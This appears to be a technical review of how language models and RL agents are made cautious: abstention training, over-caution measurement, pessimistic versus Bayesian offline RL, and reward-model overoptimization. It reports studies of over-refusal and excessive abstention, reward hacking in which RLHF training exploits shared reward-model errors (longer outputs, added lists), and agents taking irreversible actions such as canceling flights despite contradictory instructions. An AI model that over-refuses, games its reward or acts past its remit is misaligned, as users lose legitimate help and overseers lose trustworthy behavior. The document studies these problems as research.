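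In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to say "I don't know" when a question is unanswerable and explain what information is missing. The model first learned from 4,600 examples of reasoning, some of which ended with such a response. It then went through reinforcement learning on a set of questions, about 30 percent of which were unanswerable. On those, "I don't know" earned 0.3 points, plus another 0.7 if a second model judged that the explanation identified the missing information. On answerable questions, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer earned 0 and "I don't know" lost 1 point.

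Suppose the model thinks a question has a probability $u$ of being unanswerable, and a 50 percent chance of getting it right otherwise. Answering earns $0.5(1-u)$ on average. Abstaining with a good explanation earns $u-(1-u)$, which is higher only if $u$ is above 0.6. Without a good explanation, the threshold is 0.83. If the question certainly has an answer, even a guess with no real chance of being right earns more than abstaining. The reward therefore trains the model to recognize unanswerable questions but discourages it from admitting ignorance about answerable ones, which reinforced hesitation encourages.

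On test questions of the same kinds, the model abstained on 68 percent of unanswerable ones, up from 9 percent before training, and correctly explained the problem on 55 percent. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, abstained on 52 percent. Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 49 to 57 percent, but wrongful abstentions also rose slightly. A version trained without unanswerable questions abstained on only 4 percent of them.

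Much of the ability to abstain seems to have been present before training. Putting five worked examples in the untrained model's prompt raised its abstention on unanswerable questions from 9 to 59 percent. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports something similar for models that write out long chains of reasoning. Their internal signals indicate that a problem has no solution, but they answer it anyway. Measuring those signals could help even when the written response shows no doubt.

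### Does learned abstention carry over, and does it last?

Trained abstention can transfer to new questions in the same field. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on short medical questions and tested it on a different exam with long case descriptions. With a penalty of 5, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 83 percent, the model was right on 87 percent of the familiar questions it answered and 86 percent of the unfamiliar ones, but it answered only about 6 to 7 percent of each kind. Abstain-R1's abstention on unanswerable questions also rose on two benchmarks it hadn't trained on, from 82 to 91 percent on one and from 30 to 40 percent on the other, though these gains were smaller than the gain on its own test.

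Ordinary training doesn't produce abstention that works across subjects. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models of the time on 20 datasets, with questions that had unknown answers, false premises, missing details or outdated information. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention worse by 24 percent on average, even in math and science, which such training targets. That fits the argument about scoring, because this kind of training usually rewards right answers and treats a wrong answer no worse than an abstention.

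Small changes to the training data can also move abstention in either direction. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated which fine-tuning examples most affected abstention in four open models. They rewrote the responses in 2.5 percent of the data and retrained each model from the same starting point. The models abstained more on unanswerable questions when the new responses abstained, and less when they encouraged answering. Rewriting random examples had much smaller effects. One influential example was a confident comparison of two obscure pieces of music, the type of example one would suspect after reading *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*.

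Rewriting the examples that already favored abstention often produced a large early gain that faded as training went on. These experiments changed the data within a single round of fine-tuning. A harder test would take a model that had already learned to abstain and fine-tune it on an unrelated task, as companies routinely do when they adapt a model.

Further training can distort explicit estimates too, but the damage may be easier to repair. Preference optimization trains a model to favor preferred responses over rejected ones. In all four model families that Moon tested, it made the models more overconfident on multiple-choice questions, by 9 percentage points on average. It barely changed their accuracy or how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Rescaling the confidence scores removed most of their added error. A designer who measures confidence can therefore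 recalibrate on a few hundred labeled questions after each update, whereas a model that no longer says "I don't know" when it should has to be trained to do so again.

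## What useful behavior does each route give up?

An agent with built-in pessimism tends to pass up good options because they are rare in the data, while an agent that uses explicit uncertainty estimates can pass up options whose uncertainty is overestimated. Explicit estimates can also guide an agent without making it pessimistic, which helps most when the behavior recorded in the data was poor. When that behavior was good, heavy caution can be worth the options lost and can even make up for a wrong reward.

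### How to measure over-caution

When a system avoids an option, it produces no evidence about whether the option was good, so measuring over-caution requires trying what the system avoided. A designer with a simulator can train versions of an agent at several levels of caution and compare their scores. A version's over-caution is the best score among less cautious versions minus its own score. If an agent scores 50 with no caution penalty, 80 with a weak one and 60 with a strong one, the strong penalty loses 20 points to over-caution and the weak one loses none.

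For an answering system, the equivalent is to make it answer the questions it declined. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) does this with a second prompt that requires an answer. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions and gets 510 right. When forced to answer the other 300, it gets 90 right. By declining those questions, it gave up 90 of 600 right answers, or 15 percent. But only 30 percent of the forced answers were right, so under Chow's rule the model should decline that group at any threshold above 0.3. The caution is excessive if the forced answers are right more often than the threshold.

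Some tests of honesty don't detect over-caution. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) use 3,000 questions that they expect models to be unable to answer, such as questions about invented entities or very obscure facts. Their restraint score is the share of responses in which the model abstains or hedges. A model that declines every question therefore gets a perfect score, and a model lowers its score if it knows an obscure fact and states it without hedging.

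The two main causes of over-caution are inflated uncertainty estimates and penalties that ignore uncertainty, and they need different remedies. Suppose a recorded action is worth 0.5, and an unrecorded action has a predicted value of 0.8 with an uncertainty of 0.2. An agent that subtracts the uncertainty scores the unrecorded action at 0.6 and takes it. If the agent overestimates the uncertainty as 0.4, the score drops to 0.4 and it chooses the recorded action instead. Recalibrating the estimate would fix this. A method that subtracts 0.4 from every unrecorded action makes the same choice, but a better uncertainty estimate wouldn't help because the method doesn't use one. CQL's penalty is closer to this uniform subtraction. An and colleagues found that their ensemble method, EDAC, chose actions farther from the data than CQL did.

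### An uncertainty estimate without pessimism

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, built an agent called NEUBAY that estimates uncertainty but doesn't penalize it. Let $J(\pi,m)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ if $m$ is the true environment. A pessimistic agent and a Bayesian agent solve different problems:

$$\max_\pi\,\min_{m\in\mathcal M}J(\pi,m)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_\pi\,\mathbb{E}_{m\sim P}\big[J(\pi,m)\big].$$

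The pessimistic agent prepares for the worst candidate environment that fits the data. The Bayesian agent gives each such environment a probability and maximizes its probability-weighted average return.

A two-armed bandit shows the difference. Arm 0 pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. Every recorded pull is of arm 0, so the data contain nothing about arm 1. Ni and colleagues fitted an ensemble of reward models to these data. The models' predictions varied much more for arm 1, where the estimated uncertainty was about ten times as large as for arm 0. In the test, the agent then got 100 pulls and saw the result of each.

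If the designer subtracts a large enough multiple of the uncertainty from the reward, the agent always pulls arm 0, even if arm 1 would give a reward every time. The Bayesian agent has no such penalty. It trains on imaginary bandits drawn from the ensemble, and in some of them arm 1 is the better arm. Its choices can depend on the rewards so far, so it learns to try arm 1 early and then settle on whichever arm seems better.

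A simple version of this strategy tries arm 1 ten times and keeps it only if it pays at least six times. If arm 1 pays 20 percent of the time, the strategy earns about 47 on average, compared with 50 for always pulling arm 0. If arm 1 pays 80 percent of the time, the strategy earns about 79. Ni and colleagues also found a small loss in their experiment when arm 1 was worse and a large gain when it was better.

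The gain depends on the learner being able to try an arm and then stop using it. A learner that must pick one arm permanently can't do this, and even ten bad trials on hospital patients could be unacceptable. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

### NEUBAY on simulated robots

On realistic tasks, removing the penalty brings back inflated Q-values, particularly at the states where simulated rollouts end. NEUBAY's remedy is to make the rollouts much longer. After a rollout of $H$ steps, the training target is

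$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\,\hat r_{j+1}+\gamma^H Q ,$$

where the $\hat r$ are simulated rewards and $Q$ is the network's estimate for everything after the rollout. With $\gamma=0.99$, the weight on that estimate is 0.95 for 5 steps, 0.53 for 64 and 0.006 for 512. An inflated $Q$ therefore does little harm at the end of a long rollout.

The simulator's errors accumulate over long rollouts, so NEUBAY uses its uncertainty estimate to decide when to end them. It trains 100 dynamics models and measures how much their predictions differ. A rollout ends when the disagreement exceeds the highest level found at any recorded step. Unlike MOReL, NEUBAY adds no penalty at that point and uses the Q-value to estimate the remaining return, so an uncertain state can still have a high estimated value.

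A stricter cutoff performed worse. Ni and colleagues lowered the cutoff to the 90th percentile of the disagreement at recorded steps, which shortened the rollouts. The average score on D4RL's 12 walking-robot datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5 because the inflated Q-values returned.

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets and counted how often it was among the best methods.

| Type of dataset | Number of datasets | NEUBAY among the best |
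|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

It had the highest average score so far on seven datasets, but only three of those leads were statistically significant. On the 12 walking-robot datasets it averaged 80.1, compared with 83.6 for the best pessimistic method. In D4RL's mazes it averaged 28.8, versus 64.9 for the best pessimistic method that uses a simulator. Giving up pessimism therefore helps mainly where the recorded behavior is poor or varied. As usual on these benchmarks, the researchers tuned some settings for each dataset by running agents in the real environment.

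Another experiment added an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY and left everything else unchanged, which isolates the effect of pessimism. On the walking robots, a light penalty barely changed the average score, while the heaviest lowered it from 80.1 to 57.4. Results on individual datasets varied much more. Heavy penalties significantly hurt performance on six of eight low-quality datasets, but on the hopper's medium dataset a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The datasets that gained a lot each needed a different penalty strength.

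### Caution, boldness and the worst case

Worst-case theory doesn't always favor pessimism. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, studied bandits with a fixed record, where the learner picks the arm with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_i+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}} .$$

Here $\hat\mu_i$ is the average reward of arm $i$ and $n_i$ is its number of pulls. A negative $\alpha$ gives a lower confidence bound, zero gives the greedy choice, and a positive $\alpha$ gives an optimistic rule that favors uncertain arms. A method is minimax optimal if no other method has a substantially smaller loss in its own worst case. Xiao and colleagues prove that all three choices are minimax optimal, up to a logarithmic factor, as long as $\alpha$ isn't too far from zero.

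Pessimistic and optimistic algorithms lose about the same amount in their worst cases because both cases depend on the arm with the fewest pulls. If that arm has been pulled $n$ times, the data can't reliably reveal a difference of about $1/\sqrt n$ between it and the others. A pessimistic algorithm misses the arm when it is better by that much, and an optimistic one may pick it when it is worse by that much.

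Buckman and colleagues' argument for pessimism still holds because they make a different comparison. Their bound on the loss is small when the data cover a good policy well, whereas Xiao and colleagues' worst case includes problems in which the best arm is the one with almost no data.

Such problems may be uncommon. A pessimist does well if the record has plenty of data on at least one good arm. An optimist needs plenty of data on all the arms worse than some good one to rule them out. If a random half of ten arms has plenty of data and the rest have one pull each, Xiao and colleagues' result implies that the guaranteed limit on the loss is smaller for the pessimist at least 99.6 percent of the time. With two arms and plenty of data on one, the figure is only 50 percent. Simulations of actual losses followed the same pattern. Real records aren't random in this way, but people who keep records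 usually choose good actions more often than bad ones, which favors the pessimist further.

Xiao and colleagues prove that for any method, there is a problem where its loss is many times larger than that of another reasonable method, although both losses can be tiny. They also give one criterion that favors pessimism, which judges a method's loss relative to how hard it is to estimate the best arm's value. By that criterion, choosing the arm with the highest lower confidence bound is nearly optimal, while the greedy and optimistic choices can be arbitrarily worse.

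### When caution makes up for a wrong reward

Heavy caution can produce good behavior even when the reward is wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers or the negative of the true reward. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms and scored them by the true reward. The table shows some results for CQL and for ATAC, which trains its value estimates to be pessimistic about the agent's policy while still fitting the data.

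| Dataset and algorithm | True reward | Zero | Random | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium, ATAC | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper medium-replay, ATAC | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Hopper medium, CQL | 85.0 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 |
| Walker medium, CQL | 81.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
| Half-cheetah medium, CQL | 57.2 | 43.2 | 43.5 | 42.7 |

On the hopper medium dataset, ATAC did better with each wrong reward than with the true one. Plain imitation scored 53.3, so the agents were doing more than copying the recorded behavior.

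When the hopper falls, the recorded run ends, and for the tests with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues also removed the step on which it fell. An agent that falls therefore leaves the data, which a pessimistic agent treats as very bad. Suppose all recorded rewards are zero, the penalty for leaving the data is 1 at every later step, and $\gamma=0.99$. The total discounted penalty is then 61 for falling after 50 steps, but only 0.7 for falling after 500. The agent learns to stay upright as long as it can, and in this dataset the longest runs also have the highest true returns. The negative reward penalizes every upright step, but the agent still avoids falling if the penalty for leaving the data is larger.

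Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct. They prove that it exists in algorithms from both routes, including MOPO, MOReL and the practical algorithm of Xie and colleagues, if the pessimism is strong enough. NEUBAY has no penalty, so it lacks this incentive.

The data must also be biased so that staying within them for a long time requires good behavior. Expert recordings have this bias because the agent can stay within them only by acting like the expert. Records of runs that end at a mistake often have it too. The half-cheetah's runs, however, all last 1,000 steps no matter how badly it moves, so CQL with wrong rewards did roughly as well as imitation. The hopper's medium-replay dataset contains many kinds of behavior, which gives an agent many ways to stay within the data, and wrong rewards lowered ATAC's score. Varied data can therefore hurt an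 agent trained with the wrong reward, even though they help when the reward is right.

Designers can also create a helpful bias in the training data. Li and colleagues removed every unsafe step from 16 safety datasets and trained ordinary pessimistic agents on what remained. One of these agents, ATAC, stayed near or below the permitted level of harm on most of the datasets, but exceeded it by about three to six times on the four in which a robot must move in a circle.

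A pessimistic agent can also preserve bad habits in the data it learns from. If the data reflect social prejudice, for instance, the agent will tend to stay close to that behavior, and Li and colleagues warn that relabeling the rewards may not correct this.

On the hopper's medium dataset, ATAC scored 94.0 with no reward information, while NEUBAY scored 54.2 with the true reward and 105.8 after Ni and colleagues added a penalty. Much of the benefit of pessimism on that dataset may come from keeping the robot upright. Li and colleagues recommend also testing every algorithm with wrong rewards to find out how much of its score depends on the reward.

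### Training on "I don't know"

Training a language model to abstain on questions it got wrong, as in R-Tuning, can make it give fewer right answers. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) report in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* that such training lowered accuracy from 45.05 to 28.57 percent on TriviaQA and from 24.65 to 15.93 percent on Natural Questions, a loss of more than a third of the model's right answers in each case.

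They trace the loss to two conflicts in the training data. In the first, questions that look almost identical to the model get opposite targets. For example, a model might guess one obscure mountain's height correctly and another's incorrectly. Training then pushes it to answer the first question and decline the second, and it may learn to decline both.

The second conflict arises because fine-tuning can also improve the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on questions it already answered well. Among multiple-choice questions where the model had initially given the right option a probability below 50 percent, that probability rose for 69 percent. An "I don't know" target chosen before training can therefore be out of date before training ends.

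Zhu and colleagues' remedy, CRaFT, starts with a trial round of training on questions the model knows well. It then discards the "I don't know" examples on which the trial improved the model's answers. It keeps the remaining examples where the model was least certain, along with the questions the model should answer and was most certain about. For open-ended questions, it measures certainty by how similar ten sampled answers are. CRaFT therefore uses an explicit uncertainty estimate to help decide what caution to build in. Zhu and colleagues found that it reduced over-refusal and improved overall performance.

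A model can get a low over-refusal score simply because it hardly ever refuses. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), R-Tuning raised the over-refusal score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0 to 0.105 when the model answered without retrieved documents. Four variants of another training method produced scores between 0 and 0.039, but under the three that produced a score of 0, the model declined fewer than 2 percent of questions.

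Explicit uncertainty estimates can also make a system too cautious. At a strict threshold, Terven and colleagues' recalibrated P(True) method withheld almost every answer, while their learned selector still released many.

### Acting too readily and too rarely

An agent that can send emails or transfer money should stop in some situations and go ahead in others. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests both with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. Acting is right in one task of each pair and wrong in the other because of a single difference, such as a missing instruction, a broken tool or two records that contradict each other. An agent passes a pair only if it acts in the first task and explicitly declines or asks for clarification in the second. An agent that always acts or always declines scores zero, and one that chooses at random passes at most 25 percent of pairs.

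The researchers tested 17 models available by spring 2026. On average, the models passed 80.6 percent of the tasks that called for action and 59.1 percent of those that called for restraint. The table shows three of them.

| Model | Acted when it should | Abstained when it should | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
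| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 have almost the same paired score, but for different reasons. Gemini more often acted when it shouldn't have, while Claude more often failed to act when it should have. Failures to act include tasks that were too hard for the agent, so their number is an upper limit on how often the agent was over-cautious.

The agents weren't more careful when the stakes were higher. They declined 63 percent of the time on tasks that would change something and 62 percent on tasks that only required a report. When the problem emerged only during the task, 74 percent of failures came from agents that had received the relevant information from a tool and continued anyway. Several models canceled a flight before they noticed that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Caution is useful only if it comes before the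 irreversible step, and a test that scores only the final message would miss this failure.

Restraint didn't always improve with ability. Newer Claude and Gemini models abstained correctly more often than older ones, but newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at abstaining.

### Changing the caution after training

An explicit rule is easiest to adjust when it applies only to finished outputs. If a classifier or language model is too cautious, the designer can lower the threshold without more training.

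In offline reinforcement learning this advantage mostly disappears, because the penalty usually affects training. After changing the penalty in NEUBAY's experiments, Ni and colleagues could reuse the dynamics models, which took six hours to train for one dataset, but still needed another 4.4 hours to train the agent. Built-in methods have the same problem. With the true rewards, Li and colleagues' best setting for CQL's strength $\alpha$ ranged from 0.1 to 100 across datasets, and each run took about 5.5 hours. Trying each of their four candidate values once would take 22 hours, plus trials in the real environment to compare the results. Deep-SPIBB is a partial exception, since a designer can change the limit on its final policy without relearning the values.

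For a language model trained to abstain, the prompt is the main control left after training. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, changing the strength of the prompt's instruction and the share of its examples that show refusals shifted a model's overall tendency to refuse. But this shift doesn't ensure that the model refuses the right questions, and its size is hard to predict.

The control can also behave more like a switch. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. Half of the training prompts included an explicit instruction to do so. When the researchers left the instruction out of every test prompt, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. They recommend keeping the instruction in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before every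 conversation.

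## What happens when something optimizes against the caution?

Optimization tends to exploit weaknesses in both kinds of caution. When a language model is trained to maximize a learned score, an ensemble of scoring models catches errors that differ among its members but misses the ones they share. Built-in penalties limit how far training can move the model toward any error, including a shared one, but their guarantees depend on assumptions that real models may not meet. Outside adversaries can manipulate both confidence scores and a model's trained tendency to abstain.

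Training can work against the caution even if nobody wants a bad result, because it reinforces whatever raises the score. An outside adversary has a goal, such as getting a wrong answer accepted, and can choose inputs or alter the model to reach it.

### Overoptimizing a learned reward

Developers commonly train chat models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a separate network called a reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, a person prefers an answer with score $r_1$ to one with score $r_2$ with probability

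$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}} .$$

A lead of 1 point means a 73 percent chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a lead of 5 points means a 99.3 percent chance. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the chat model to produce high-scoring answers.

At first the answers improve, but with more training the score often keeps rising while their real quality falls. Researchers call this overoptimization or reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats it as a problem of making decisions with a misspecified model. Typical symptoms are repetitive, overlong or stylistically exaggerated answers.

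The usual safeguard is a penalty for departing from a reference model, generally the same language model before this stage of training. Training then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)}\right],$$

where $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second average is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. This is built-in pessimism, since the penalty involves no estimate of the reward model's uncertainty.

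The best policy for this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\rm ref}\,e^{r/\lambda}$. If the reward model overrates an answer by 1 point, the error multiplies that answer's odds relative to a correctly scored one by $e^{1/\lambda}$. This factor is 2.7 for $\lambda=1$, 148 for $\lambda=0.2$ and 22,000 for $\lambda=0.1$. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact formula for the loss in true reward, in which the reward model's errors enter through this exponential.

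### Ensembles of reward models

The explicit remedy is to train several reward models $R_1,\dots,R_k$ and lower the score where they disagree. One way is to use the lowest of their scores. Another is to subtract a multiple of their variance from their mean $\bar R$:

$$\min_i R_i\qquad\text{or}\qquad \bar R-\kappa\,\frac1k\sum_i\big(R_i-\bar R\big)^2 .$$

Suppose four reward models give an answer 2 points and a fifth gives it −3. The mean is 1 and the variance is 4, so the answer scores −3 under the first rule (the minimum) and −1 under the second (the mean minus $\kappa$ times the variance, with $\kappa=0.5$). An answer that all five models score at 0.5 has a lower mean but ranks higher under both pessimistic rules.

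Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive these rules from a single formula. For an ensemble, their pessimistic score is

$$-\lambda\log\left(\frac1k\sum_i e^{-R_i/\lambda}\right),$$

with the same $\lambda$ as in the KL penalty. It approaches the plain mean when $\lambda$ is large and the lowest score when $\lambda$ is small. Expanding it and keeping two terms gives the mean minus the variance divided by $2\lambda$, which suggests a value for $\kappa$ that designers otherwise have to find by tuning. With $\lambda=1$, the disputed answer scores −1.4.

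Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested both pessimistic rules. They replaced human raters with a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model so they could measure "true" quality at any point. The gold model labeled pairs of answers to 46,000 instructions. In one version of the data, they flipped 25 percent of the labels, because human raters disagree about that often. They trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds, then optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter language model against them.

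One method of optimization was best-of-n sampling, which generates $n$ answers and returns the one with the highest score. Even with 12,500 answers per prompt, neither pessimistic rule led to overoptimization, while the plain mean did when the labels were noisy. Compared with single reward models, the ensembles raised final quality by up to about 30 percent when the labels were clean and 75 percent when they were noisy.

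Reinforcement learning optimized the scores harder. The pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty ($\lambda=0.01$). With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization took a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered quality. So an explicit uncertainty estimate with a little built-in pessimism worked better than a KL penalty alone.

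*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a lower confidence bound to best-of-n sampling. It is hard to find an uncertainty estimate that detects the kinds of unfamiliarity relevant to the reward, because an answer in an unusual format may be easy to judge and an ordinary-looking one may be hard.

### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble can measure only the errors on which its members differ. Write each member's score as

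$$R_i=r^*+b+\varepsilon_i ,$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward, $b$ is an error that all the members make, and $\varepsilon_i$ is each member's own error. The variance across members depends only on the $\varepsilon_i$. If $b$ is 2 points and the individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the lowest of five scores is still 1.4 points too high on average.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) looked for such errors in reward models trained on real annotations. For each of three tasks and three model sizes, they pretrained five language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out data from the same source. But when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time on two of the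 tasks.

Ensembles of reward models worked best when their members differed in pretraining. For Reddit posts, the largest such ensemble chose summaries that a still larger reward model scored above the original model's 90 percent of the time. The figure was 87.3 percent for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3 percent for an average single reward model. Taking the plain mean of the members' scores usually worked about as well as combining them with pessimistic rules.

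Reinforcement learning still exploited errors that every member of the ensemble shared. In the human data for a helpful assistant, about 8 percent of answers contained a list, and raters preferred those answers no more often than others. After training against the ensemble, roughly half the answers contained one. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. When the model was rewarded for factual consistency, its summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

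The ensemble members agreed because they had learned similar patterns from the same data and extended them in the same way. If longer summaries are slightly better within the range that people rated, a reward model may give a very long summary a very high score, and so may the other models in the ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, which is where optimization leads. They suggest uncertainty estimates that account for distance from that data.

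Adding members to the ensemble would not remove the error they share. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble grows, the true reward from training on its mean score approaches the true reward from training on $r^*+b$. The difference shrinks as one over the square root of the number of members, so going from five to 500 reduces the effect of individual errors about tenfold.

This may explain why Coste and colleagues got better results. They flipped labels at random, whereas human raters' mistakes may consistently favor some feature, such as length. The same caveat applies to *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), in which a single reward model with three output layers performed about as well as three complete reward models. This design saves a lot of computation, but the outputs share nearly all their weights, so they are likely to share errors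 too.

### A supervised loss as built-in pessimism

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a language model on the human comparisons without a separate reward model. Since the best policy under the KL penalty is proportional to $\pi_{\rm ref}\,e^{r/\lambda}$, any policy implies a reward, $\lambda\log(\pi/\pi_{\rm ref})$ plus a constant for each prompt. DPO fits this implied reward to the comparisons. For a preferred answer $y_+$ and a rejected answer $y_-$, the loss is

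$$-\log\sigma\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_+|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_+|x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_-|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_-|x)}\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac1{1+e^{-z}} .$$

This loss can leave much of the model's behavior undetermined. Suppose there are three possible answers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the data contain only one comparison, where someone preferred $a$ to $b$. The loss is lowest when $b$ has probability zero, no matter how the remaining probability is divided between $a$ and $c$. The model may then give the worthless answer $c$ half the time, even though $c$ never appeared in the data.

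Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, give this example and fix the problem by adding an ordinary supervised loss, $-\log\pi(y_+|x)$, which rewards imitation of the preferred answers. In the example, it moves all the probability to $a$. Others had already combined the two losses. Liu and colleagues showed that the combination amounts to pessimism about the reward. They start from

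$$\max_\pi\min_r\Big\{\eta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\rm base}[r]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big)+L(r)\Big\},$$

where $L(r)$ measures how badly the reward function $r$ fits the comparisons and $\eta$ sets the degree of pessimism. The inner minimum looks for a reward function that makes the policy look bad without fitting the data too poorly. Xie and colleagues' practical algorithm for offline reinforcement learning does the same with value functions. The baseline, here the preferred answers in the data, is necessary because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

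The supervised loss then appears in three steps.

1. Swap the maximum and the minimum, so that the policy responds to a fixed reward function.
2. The best response is proportional to $\pi_{\rm ref}\,e^{r/\lambda}$, so replace $r$ with the reward that the policy implies.
3. The constants for each prompt cancel. What remains is the DPO loss plus $\eta\lambda$ times the supervised loss on the baseline answers.

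The guarantee limits how far the trained model can fall short of any other policy that the data cover well, and this limit shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ comparisons. It assumes that human preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the candidate reward functions are bounded and include the true one. The swap in step 1 also requires a form of convexity, which holds if the average of any two candidate reward functions is also a candidate. Networks of a fixed size generally don't meet this condition, because a single network of that size usually can't represent the average of two networks' outputs.

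The experimental gains were modest. For two chat models with about 7 billion parameters each, GPT-4 preferred the new method's answers to DPO's 56 and 54 percent of the time. Each figure comes from 150 comparisons, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points. Neither result is therefore clearly different from an even split. Both models' scores on two public chat benchmarks also rose slightly.

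### Replacing KL with chi-squared

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove that adding a supervised loss can fail without the convexity condition. They attribute overoptimization to the KL penalty, which grows too slowly as the model moves away from the reference. Their alternative is the chi-squared divergence, which gives the objective

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\frac{\lambda}{2}D,\qquad D=\sum_y\frac{\big(\pi(y)-\pi_{\rm ref}(y)\big)^2}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y)} .$$

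CQL penalizes this same $D$ in offline reinforcement learning, but with the behavior policy in place of the reference model. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, training can multiply an answer's probability by up to $e^{R/\lambda}$ under the KL penalty and up to $1+R/\lambda$ under the chi-squared penalty. For $R=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

A simplified version of an example by Huang and colleagues shows the effect. The reference model gives a decent answer, with a true reward of 0.5, half the time. It gives one particular bad answer 0.5 percent of the time and other bad answers the rest of the time, all with a true reward of 0. The reward model scores every answer correctly except the rare bad one, which it scores at 1. The formulas give the best policy under each penalty.

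| Policy | Decent answer | Overrated answer | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 0.5% | 0.25 |
| KL, $\lambda=0.1$ | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |
| KL, best possible $\lambda$ (0.22) | 83% | 8% | 0.42 |
| Chi-squared, $\lambda=0.1$ | 97% | 3% | 0.48 |

With a weak KL penalty, training makes the model worse than it was at the start. A stronger KL penalty prevents this but leaves more of the bad answers other than the overrated one. The chi-squared penalty removes those bad answers and still keeps the overrated one rare.

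Chi-squared has this advantage because it tracks the statistical error. The reward model's average error on another policy's answers is at most about $\sqrt{1+D}$ times its average error on the reference model's answers. Buckman and colleagues' margin for offline reinforcement learning contains the same factor. Huang and colleagues also let $\lambda$ shrink as $1/\sqrt n$, so the pessimism fades as comparisons accumulate. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing $\log z$ with $z+\log z$, where $z=\pi/\pi_{\rm ref}$. The logarithm keeps some KL penalty in the mixture for technical reasons.

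They prove that with a well-chosen $\lambda$, the trained model very probably falls short of any given policy by at most a multiple of

$$e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{1+D^*}{n}},$$

where $D^*$ is the divergence between that policy and the reference model. No convexity is necessary. The proof does assume that both answers in each comparison came from the reference model, that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the implied rewards are bounded, and that the language model can represent the best policy under the penalty. The ideal $\lambda$ also depends on quantities the designer doesn't know.

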